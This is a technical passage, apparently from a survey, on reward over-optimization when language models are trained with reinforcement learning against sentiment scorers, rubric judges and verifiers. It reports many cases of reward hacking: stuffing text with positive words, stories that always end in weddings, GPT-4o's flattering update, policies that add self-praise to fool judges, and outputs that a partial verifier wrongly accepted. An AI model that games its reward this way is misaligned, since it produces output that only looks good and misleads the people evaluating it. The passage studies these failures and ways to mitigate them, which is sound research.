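
R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the gain in true reward. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). According to the formula, a policy has therefore lost its entire gain when its KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak.

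The formula was fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. A similar formula for best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, passed a stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher true rewards and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. These models had to judge answers to all sorts of instructions, so a sentiment project may need fewer comparisons. A larger policy didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one.

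Some shortfall is unavoidable even if the scorer has no loopholes. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error, and the reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. If texts are chosen by their proxy score, the true reward rises on average by only half as much as the proxy, because the other half of the gain is error. Gao and colleagues point out that in this case the true reward would keep rising with the proxy. It fell in their experiments, so simple random error can't be the whole explanation.

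*Direct Preference Optimization* removed the separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this kind also over-optimize. The same formula fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is still uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their model, the gain can't exceed

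σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible responses. The constant p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given opening, and it reflects how well labels collected on one opening carry over to another. When K is larger than the logarithm, moving the policy further can't help, because the labels don't contain enough information to choose better texts. Tests with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, and up to 300,000 comparisons, matched the predicted growth closely.

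This may explain why Ziegler and colleagues saw no difference between 5,000 and 20,000 choices at their target of 10 nats. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raises the limit by about 4 percent when p = 1 and by about 14 percent when p = 0.01. These figures apply only roughly, because their labelers picked one continuation out of four instead of comparing pairs, but differences of this size would be hard to detect in their evaluation.

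All three studies examine scorers trained on comparisons. VADER relies on a fixed word list, so more comparisons can't improve it, and nobody has published such a curve for a scorer of this kind.

### Stuffing a text with positive words

For rule-based scorers, we can calculate some of the gaming in advance. The table compares VADER's score with the word sum that Marks and colleagues used as their reward, which adds the word values, divides by 5 and caps the result at 10. Each multiplier is the factor by which the best policy raises the base model's odds of producing a text with the listed number of uses of "great" rather than one with no sentiment words. The calculations use β = 0.2 for VADER and β = 0.5 for the word sum.

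| Uses of "great" | VADER's score | Multiplier | Word sum | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 23 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 128 | 3.1 | 490 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 143 | 6.2 | 243,000 |
| 17 | 0.997 | 146 | 10 | 485 million |
| 30 | 0.999 | 148 | 10 | 485 million |

Under VADER, repeating "great" adds little to the score after the fifth use, whereas under the word sum it keeps raising the score until the seventeenth. Whether repetition is worthwhile also depends on how likely the base model is to write another "great". Under the word sum, a sixth is worth adding if the base model makes it at least 29 percent as likely as a neutral word in the same place. Under VADER, it must be at least 96 percent as likely. Language models often continue a repetition once it has begun, so the lower threshold may not be hard to meet.

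VADER's formula compresses its scores, but a policy can still exploit it with simpler tricks. The text "but GREAT!!!" scores 0.86, slightly more than two plain uses of "great", because VADER gives bonuses for capitals, exclamation marks and words after "but". A policy could also tell sad stories in pleasant words, as in "She lost her best friend", without the text looking odd.

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports word stuffing with a related reward. The researchers trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip. The reward compared this list with human labels using emotion wheels, which are diagrams that group related emotions. Since the metric ignored synonyms, it did not penalize extra words, and each one was another chance to match a label. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words. The researchers had also dropped the KL penalty because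 they found that it held back performance.

The follow-up, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares three length penalties. If the model lists n emotions and the correct labels number m, the program multiplies the reward by one of these factors whenever n is larger than m:

| Factor | Value for 6 words and 3 labels | Score on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
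| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, and the scores fell by less than one point. In repeat runs, the differences between the penalties were about as large as the random variation. The score without a penalty comes from the metric that the model had gamed, so the small drop may not be a loss. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate, and Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. But with the logarithmic factor, a list of two words earns nothing when only one label is correct, because log m is then 0.

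This test measured how well the model recognized emotions, not whether it could write cheerful text, but the same mechanism would apply to a word list used as a sentiment reward. The trained model also did slightly worse than its predecessor on ordinary sentiment analysis, partly because it kept naming subtle emotions when "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

### The stories that ended in weddings

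The best-known example of gaming a learned sentiment scorer comes from a second-hand account on an internet forum, with no published data behind it. According to the account, researchers at OpenAI accidentally over-optimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment, after which every story it wrote ended in a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition to the wedding was usually smooth and sensible, but in at least one case the policy inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

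One explanation in the same discussion is that the scorer classified sentiment poorly and was much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If a wedding gets the highest score after any opening, training pushes the policy to write only about weddings. The published samples from the 2019 experiment often mention smiles, which may be a milder case of the same problem.

Suppose the reward is a classifier's log-odds, and a wedding scores 8 while other happy endings score 6, a difference in happiness that readers might not notice. Suppose also that the base model writes the other happy endings 100 times as often as weddings. With β = 0.2, the gap of 2 multiplies the relative odds of a wedding by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy writes about 220 weddings for each happy ending of another kind.

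Each of these stories could be coherent and cheerful on its own. The scorer evaluates one text at a time, so it cannot detect that the last hundred stories ended the same way.

A better-documented case involves approval instead of sentiment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert describes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during training. Offline tests looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning always improves whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise.

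### What a limit on the score prevents

A bounded score limits how far training can go. For two continuations y₁ and y₂ of the same opening, the formula for the best policy gives

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = ( ρ(y₁|x) / ρ(y₂|x) ) · exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / β )

If all scores lie between −1 and 1, two scores differ by at most 2, so the relative odds of two continuations can change by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The best policy therefore can't make any continuation more than e^(2/β) times as probable as it was, which keeps its KL divergence below 2/β. With VADER and β = 0.2, this limit is 10 nats.

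In practice, capping the score protects against nonsense largely because ordinary happy texts already score close to the maximum. In the example at the start of this section, nonsense scored 3 and a happy ending scored 1. If the happy ending scored 0.9 and nonsense could score at most 1, the best policy with β = 0.2 would write nonsense 0.15 percent of the time, down from 95 percent.

Log-odds have no such limit, but the probability computed from them cannot exceed 1. Log-odds of 6 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.9997. If this probability were the reward in the wedding example, the odds of a wedding against another happy ending would rise by about 1 percent with β = 0.2, and by 24 percent even with β = 0.01. A developer worried about extreme scores can therefore keep the neural classifier and use its probability as the reward, rather than switch to VADER.

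Limiting the score helps only if the limit is small compared with β. With β = 0.5, the word sum's limits of −10 and 10 still allow the relative odds of two texts to change by a factor of up to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A program that keeps lowering β until the policy reaches a target divergence also keeps raising this factor. A bounded scorer can still give its highest score to the wrong text.

When a scorer has no maximum score, the effect of optimizing against it depends largely on how often it makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares errors whose probability falls quickly with size (light tails) and errors whose probability falls slowly (heavy tails). With light tails, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy produce texts of ever higher true quality, but with heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while their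 texts are no better on average than the base model's.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The base model then writes a text that the scorer overrates by more than 10,000 points once in 100 million attempts. If a policy made such texts 1 percent of its output, its average score would rise by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the base model would be only 0.13 nats, because only 1 percent of the output changes. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 100 points would take a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats, and almost any KL penalty would outweigh the gain.

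Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. They note that heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere, so future rewards may be heavy-tailed. VADER's score and a classifier's probability are both bounded, so if the true reward is also bounded, their errors can't be heavy-tailed.

### Remedies and the failures they address

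The KL penalty discourages a policy from drifting into text unlike anything the base model writes. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher true reward. The researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty is also weak against the scorer's errors on ordinary text. The base model could easily write "She lost her best friend", so a policy can favour such sentences without moving far from the base model.

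New human labels help when the policy has moved to texts that the reward model never saw, and more training on the old labels doesn't replace them. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model four times on the same comparisons didn't change the true reward, whereas training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Labels collected during training didn't help in the 2019 sentiment experiment, but they might help when the policy diverges by more than the 10 nats in that experiment.

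An ensemble scores every text with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. This helps against errors that only one of the models makes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which ensembles reduced gaming, although according to the title of one, they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Models trained on the same labels probably share many errors, including any bias toward smiling characters learned from the labelers. An ensemble of VADER, a classifier and a preference reward model should have fewer errors in common, because the classifier and the reward model learned from different sources and VADER was not trained at all. Testing such an ensemble for sentiment steering would take few resources.

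Miao and colleagues take another approach, which is to look for unusual outputs. They train the reward model to compress each text into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps to predict people's preferences and discarding the rest. Texts that gamed the reward, as identified by GPT-4, tended to lie far from the starting policy's texts in this compressed space. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance

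D = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

where h is the compressed text, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's texts. It counts a deviation more heavily in a direction in which ordinary texts vary little. The program can subtract a penalty for large distances during training. It can also flag texts so distant that fewer than 1 percent of ordinary ones would be expected to lie as far out, and a rising share of flagged texts is a reason to stop. Miao and colleagues observed the pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. But the distance describes a single text, and one wedding scene isn't unusual. The method might miss a policy that writes the same ordinary scene every time.

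When developers know what the gaming looks like, they can add a term to the reward that penalizes it. Tarek and Beheshti combined their terms as a weighted sum:

total = w₁ · (correct answer) − w₂ · (answer given away early) − w₃ · (text in the wrong place)

A neural network detected the early answers by measuring how closely the model's reasoning resembled phrases such as "the answer is definitely". So even a hand-built reward can contain a learned part that makes errors.

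An obvious addition to VADER is a penalty for repetition. If each repeat of a positive word subtracts 0.1, five uses of "great" score 0.57, less than a single use. The policy can avoid the penalty by using different positive words, as in "Great good best friend", which scores 0.94.

A fluency term could make such strings unprofitable, for instance by adding γ · log ρ(y|x), a weight times the log-probability of the text under the base model. The KL penalty already contains a term of this kind. Adding more of it changes the best policy to

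π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 + γ/β) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

Setting γ = β squares the base model's probability. If two phrases score the same, one that was ten times less common than the other becomes a hundred times less common. This suppresses original wording as well as gibberish.

Extra terms can also interfere with each other. When Lian and colleagues combined all five of their rewards, their model did worse than with two. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length didn't eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

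### Judges with written rubrics

Several papers from 2026 report that policies also game language models that judge text by a written rubric. This happens even though the rubric can require a coherent story in which something good happens, which should make the judge hard to fool with "great good best friend".

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, flattery, and answers that vouch for their own quality. A policy games the judge when training raises the bias part of its score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early example in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. A policy trained on a sentiment rubric might similarly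 end a bleak story by saying that everyone was happier than ever.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, observed the problem in short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the base model stopped improving after a few hundred steps. To address this, they had the judge compare pairs of stories written for the same prompt and rewarded each story according to the share of comparisons it won. They also added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight, so that the policy couldn't specialize in satisfying a fixed list.

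With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the resulting policy won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the base model, while the policy trained on the fixed rubric won 57.5 percent. People preferred the resulting policy's stories to the base model's 70.5 percent of the time. The human result matters more because GPT-5.2 could share biases with the language model used as the judge in training. Pairwise comparison might also have helped in the wedding case, since a wedding gives a story no advantage once every story has one, although nothing in the method directly rewards leaving it out.

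*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random. It measures gaming by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. The warning sign is a gap between the two judges' scores that grows during training, since a constant gap could just mean that one judge is more generous. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave those faults in place.

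### Errors that the training record can't reveal

A language model can also game a programmed check on a task with a clear right answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to new test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct.

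The reward rises whenever the verifier accepts more answers, whether or not they are right. If acceptance grows from 60 to 90 percent while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 50 to 80 percent, accepted correct answers fall from 30 to 18 percent of the total. The researchers made this outcome likely by supplying the misleading hint and first training the model partly on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose with reward when 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, but fell throughout when half were wrong.

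Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, even with every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. The record would be the same if all the accepted answers were correct. No correction based only on this record, including a penalty on how far the policy moves, can guarantee fewer errors without risking correct answers.

It did help to check some of the accepted answers independently and adjust the training to make the errors found there less likely. When every accepted answer was checked, 97.2 percent of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when about a quarter were checked.

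The proof covers verifiers that accept or reject an answer, but the same reasoning applies to a sentiment score. A log of continuations and their VADER scores does not show whether readers find the stories happier or just fuller of pleasant words, so someone still has to read a sample of the high-scoring continuations.

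## What each scorer does to the quality of the text

The closest published comparison between a learned scorer and a rule-based one comes from Padula and Soemers, who wanted to train language models on arithmetic and board games with programmed rewards. To test their modified copy of Hugging Face's training library, they first repeated the film-review experiment on GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Code Llama 13B, once with DistilBERT as the scorer and once with VADER.

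The two smaller models earned steadily higher rewards with either scorer, but Code Llama did not improve with either. Padula and Soemers suspect the cause is an incompatibility between the library, Llama-type models and 8-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights at low precision to save memory. They quantized only Code Llama, which could still write sensible reviews. Its failure to improve is therefore probably not evidence about the scorers or about large models.

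The runs show that PPO can raise either score, but not which scorer leads to better reviews, because each learning curve is in its own scorer's units. Padula and Soemers report no human ratings and no measure of fluency. They also didn't score the VADER-trained policy's reviews with DistilBERT or vice versa, which would have taken almost no extra work because they already had both scorers running.

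No later study seems to have made the missing comparison, and the nearest substitutes come from other tasks. *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label film-review sentences as positive or negative and explain its answers. With a rule that rewarded only correct labels, accuracy was 96.4 percent and the explanations received an average score of 3.479 from a GPT judge. With a trained reward model, accuracy was lower, at 89.7 percent, but the explanations' average score was higher, at 4.104. The judge scored only 100 answers from each model, but the pattern is plausible because the rule did not score the explanations.

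*LexReward* (2026) compared a rule-based reward with a learned one for generating legal text. The rule-based reward, which measured word overlap with a reference text, improved the writing style, but the learned reward improved it more. The learned reward seems to be based on the same taxonomy of legal writing as the tests, which would give it an advantage.

Neither task is sentiment steering, and a fair comparison would need people to read the output. *SAGA* (2026) shows that human evaluation is practical alongside an automatic reward. The study rewarded models for writing Icelandic, Danish and Norwegian sentences that a grammar parser accepted. It then measured fluency and vocabulary, and had people rate the Icelandic and Danish output.

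### Comparing policies at the same distance from the base model

Even if human readers judged the text, the comparison would be unfair if one scorer had pushed its policy much further from the base model than the other had. Using the same β doesn't prevent this, because the best policy depends on the score divided by β, and scorers use different scales.

Suppose the base model ends 80 percent of its stories neutrally, 10 percent happily, and 10 percent sadly but in pleasant words. VADER gives both the happy and the sad endings 0.6 and the neutral ones 0. A classifier gives the happy endings 3 and the others 0. The table shows the best policy for each scorer, first at the same β and then at the same KL divergence.

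| | VADER, β = 0.2 | Classifier, β = 0.2 | VADER, β = 0.29 | Classifier, β = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| Happy | 42% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Sad in pleasant words | 42% | 0% | 33% | 6% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.93 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The classifier's policy writes 58 percentage points more happy endings than VADER's at the same β, and 17 points more at the same divergence. The classifier is the better scorer in this example, but most of its lead at equal β comes from its larger scores. Dividing all its scores by ten would not change how it ranks texts, but with β still at 0.2, its policy would write only 33 percent happy endings, fewer than VADER's.

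Ziegler and colleagues matched divergences automatically. After each update, they compute the relative error e = (KL − target)/target, limit it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiply β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has moved too far, β rises, which pulls the policy back. Since β can rise by at most 2 percent per update, a fivefold increase takes about 80 updates, a small part of a run with nearly 2,000 batches. The library that Padula and Soemers used also adjusts β during training, so their two scorers may have led to similar divergences, but their paper doesn't report the values.

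Putting the scores on a common scale is a partial solution. *PoEM* (2026) standardizes 20 programmed rewards, subtracting each reward's mean over 36,000 responses and dividing by its standard deviation. But rewards with equal standard deviations can still influence the policy by different amounts, because the best policy depends heavily on the highest scores. A classifier's log-odds can keep rising, while VADER's score is capped at 1.

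GRPO rescales the scores within each group of continuations. According to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), it computes

A = ( r − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )

Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the advantage A unchanged, so the scorer's scale largely doesn't matter. But dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. In a group of two, VADER scores of 0.62 and 0.64 give advantages of −1 and 1, the same as scores of −0.5 and 0.9. The KL penalty is a separate term in GRPO, so researchers would still have to measure the divergence.

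A more informative method is to train at several values of β and plot the results against the divergence. Brown and colleagues did this to compare their algorithm with PPO and found almost the same curve for both, with differences that looked mostly like noise. They could use one reward model's score for both algorithms, but in a comparison of scorers the vertical axis should show human preferences, or at least a score that neither policy trained on.

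*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) comes close to this design on IMDb. It trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B with a reward model adapted from a Twitter sentiment classifier, then scored their reviews with a different classifier, SiEBERT. It recorded the SiEBERT score and the KL divergence every ten steps. The paper compares ways to protect the privacy of people who supply feedback, but the same procedure would work for VADER and DistilBERT.

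### What moving away from the base model costs

Ziegler and colleagues plotted the Amazon classifier's score against the KL divergence for policies built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The further a policy moved from its starting model, the higher its score and the less natural its text.

Raising the score further also requires increasingly more divergence from the base model. If the base model's scores are normally distributed, the best policy at a divergence of K nats raises the average by √(2K) standard deviations. An increase of two standard deviations therefore requires 2 nats, and an increase of four requires 8. A policy trained with PPO for a limited time raises the average by less at the same divergence.

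Without a KL penalty, the 2019 policy produced ungrammatical text unrelated to the openings. All six published samples read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", whether the opening was a passage about love, a remark about someone's dress or a question about an exploded aircraft. The researchers also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for unpredictable word choice. The samples then varied and contained new words and phrases, such as "Liam" and "Love this ride", but they were still gibberish. The classifier gave both policies' text average log-odds of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97 percent probability of being positive.

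Padula and Soemers also removed the penalty, using DistilBERT as the scorer, and the reward rose faster and ended higher. They caution that style or grammar may have worsened as sentiment improved. The higher reward isn't a reason to leave the penalty out, because it is expected: the penalty limits the reward by keeping the policy close to the base model. They didn't repeat the test with VADER, so the effect of removing the penalty on text quality with that scorer is unknown.

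### Fluency and diversity figures

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the missing quality measurements, but only for classifier-based methods. It steers GPT-2 large toward positive text with the tutorial's DistilBERT classifier as the main reward. Its method, RELC, also uses GPT-3.5 to mark the positive and negative phrases in each continuation, and gives the policy a small reward or penalty for each token in them.

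The test prompts were neutral openings and openings that GPT-2 large always continued negatively. The results for the other methods came from earlier papers. Quark sorts a model's outputs by score and trains the model to imitate the best group. DExperts and PPLM steer the text as the model generates it, without reinforcement learning.

| Method | Negative openings continued positively | Neutral openings continued positively | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
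|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 0% | 50% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 43% | 94% | 15.2 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 47% | 95% | 14.5 | 0.80 |
| RELC | 59% | 96% | 13.8 | 0.80 |
| DExperts | 36% | 94% | 25.8 | 0.84 |
| PPLM | 9% | 53% | 142.1 | 0.86 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, here GPT-2 XL. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The increase from 11.3 to 15.2 under PPO means the typical token became about 25 percent less probable. Distinct bigrams is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number.

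By these measures, reinforcement learning with a classifier made the text somewhat less predictable and slightly more repetitive, but it reduced fluency far less than PPLM did. The differences between PPO, Quark and RELC are harder to interpret because the figures come from different papers. A policy trained with VADER could do better or worse than any of them.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a phrase repeated several times becomes easy to predict and lowers perplexity, while an original image raises it. The choice of baseline can also determine whether training seems to help or harm fluency. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. The original model had a perplexity of 174, the version with ordinary supervised training had 123, and the RLHF version had 147. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved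 fluency compared with the original model but reduced it compared with the supervised one. These figures come from a single run, and they can't be compared with those of Cao and colleagues because the openings were different.

Some researchers put fluency into the reward. For rewriting negative sentences as positive ones, *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) uses

R = 0.6 · (classifier's probability) + 0.3 · (perplexity term) + 0.1 · (similarity in meaning)

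The perplexity term falls linearly from 1 at a perplexity of 1 to 0 at 300. An increase from 15 to 30 therefore lowers R by only 0.015, which the policy can offset by raising the probability of "positive" by 0.025. The term discourages gibberish but barely distinguishes good prose from mediocre. For rewriting positive sentences as negative, the researchers swapped the weights of the classifier and the perplexity term because they found that negative text needed more help with fluency.

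*dFlowGRPO* (2026) includes variety in the reward instead. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to complete IMDb reviews with a requested sentiment. The reward was the classifier's probability of that sentiment plus the ratio of distinct words to total words. The share of completions with the right sentiment rose from 60 to 99 percent, and the average reward rose from 1.52 to 1.987 out of 2.

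The reward is so high that the text is probably unnatural. Since the probability can't exceed 1, the average share of different words must be at least 0.987. Each completion is 32 tokens long, so a single repeated word lowers its share by at least 1/32, or about 0.03. At least 58 percent of the completions must contain no repeated word, not even a second "the". People don't usually write reviews that way, and a policy that avoids ordinary repetition to increase its reward exploits the diversity measure.

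Measures of distinct words also miss similarities in content between texts. For example, the policy that reportedly ended every story with a wedding could have described each one in different words.

### Whether training makes the output less varied

Many researchers have found that reinforcement learning makes a model's writing less varied. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the entropy of the responses, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, fell continuously during RLHF. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a similar loss of variety when the reward came from checking answers. The models gave fewer distinct answers even to questions they had never solved, which suggests that the loss spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones.

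*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, challenged a simple version of this claim. ("Mode collapse" means that a model produces only a few of the outputs it could produce.) The researchers asked several GPT-3 models for random numbers. A model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples strongly favoured 97, but a later RLHF model did not. On some prompts, the RLHF model was less predictable than the base model.

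The test measured only the next token on a handful of prompts. In the comments, one reader objected that a model can have many choices at every word and still reach the same ending. The reader also reported that the RLHF model's poems were much more alike than the earlier model's. The researchers replied that they had tried to compare whole texts using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), but got large distances for similar texts. They later added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They also said they knew of no strong reason why RLHF should narrow a model more than other fine-tuning does.

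Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested that point in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

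| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning, and the versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their diversity. This supports the Conjecture post, but those versions had no reward for good stories. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better, winning about 50 percent of comparisons. The Think and Instruct versions won over 97 percent, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

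The same experiment shows that word counts can be misleading. On story writing, the Think version's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its wording became more varied. But the stories became more similar in meaning, as the difference in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty preserves diversity. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), developers commonly add the penalty to keep some of the base model's diversity, but one group has blamed it for reducing diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports the usual view with a theoretical analysis in which diversity keeps falling without the penalty. In that analysis, the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

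The form of the KL penalty helps reconcile the two positions. The penalty is large when a policy produces text that the base model almost never writes, but small when it stops producing text that the base model does write. For example, a policy that drops half of the base model's stories and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore keeps a policy from producing gibberish, but a target of 10 nats still leaves plenty of room for its text to become monotonous.

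### Whether the type of scorer matters for variety

A preference reward model can turn a slight preference into a near-universal habit. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why. If a share p of labelers prefers one text to another, the Bradley-Terry model sets the difference between their scores to log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy then multiplies the base model's odds of writing the first text instead of the second by

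( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose the base model writes two cheerful endings equally often and 60 percent of labelers prefer one of them. When the policy writes one of the two, it chooses the preferred ending 88 percent of the time with β = 0.2 and 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1. The policy can also strongly favor one of two synonyms when people have hardly any preference between them.

VADER gives "The soup was great" and "The weather was great" the same score, 0.62. According to a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had in the base model if training with a KL penalty converges. Training on VADER this way should therefore keep the two sentences in their original proportion. A preference reward model would probably score them differently, which would change that proportion.

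But VADER narrows the vocabulary. "Great" scores 0.62 and "good" 0.44, so with β = 0.1 the best policy multiplies the odds of "great" over "good" by about 6. That policy should write about many subjects in increasingly similar superlatives. A policy trained on human choices might instead describe the same few happy events in different words. These are predictions from the formulas, and nobody seems to have tested them.

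Ties may also protect variety less in practice than in theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very small language models with a reward that scored all valid outputs equally. With β = 0.02, an average of 99.6 percent of outputs were valid, but entropy fell to 0.23. This happened with all eight base models. These models could not represent the ideal mixture of valid outputs exactly, and the training objective favoured a narrow set over a broader mixture with more errors.

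Padula and Soemers saw a more extreme case in their arithmetic experiment, where a program scored the answers. Without a KL penalty or any bonus for variety, an initially untrained model learned to answer 23 to every problem. The correct answers ranged from 0 to 45 and averaged 22.5, so 23 was usually fairly close. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to the goal of maximizing average reward, whatever the scorer.

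The content of the reward still makes some difference to diversity. Among the Olmo versions trained only with reinforcement learning, Karouzos and colleagues found that a reward for following formatting instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity, while a reward for code that passed its tests kept 88 percent. Rewards for mathematics fell in between. More specific requirements seem to reduce diversity more, so a scorer that accepts many kinds of happy text should reduce it less than one that favours a particular scene.

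High variety can also mean the policy has learned nothing. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), GPT-2 large learned to rewrite sentences with the opposite sentiment. When the reward measured similarity in meaning to another model's rewrite, it quickly rose to about 0.4 and the policy's entropy collapsed. When only an exact match was rewarded, entropy stayed high, but the policy almost never received a reward. VADER doesn't have this problem because it gives partial credit for each positive word.

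Developers can add a reward for variety to any of these scorers. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a novelty bonus to a preference reward model's score. Compared with plain PPO, this improved diversity measures by an average of 18 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14 percent for a 3-billion-parameter one.

Padula and Soemers tried two other bonuses on film reviews with the DistilBERT reward. The usual entropy bonus, which encourages uncertainty at every token, seemed to lower the reward. They then designed a bonus that averages the policy's token probabilities over a whole batch before computing the entropy, so the policy can be confident about each word as long as it uses different words in different places. This raised the batch's entropy without substantially lowering the reward, but the bonus still rewards variety in tokens rather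 than in stories.

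## How to tell whether the training worked

A rising reward shows that the policy is getting better at producing text that scores well. Testing it on new openings with the same scorer shows whether the high scores carry over, but not whether readers find the text happier. Even gibberish can score well, as when the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty earned near-perfect scores from its own classifier for strings like "easily easily easily".

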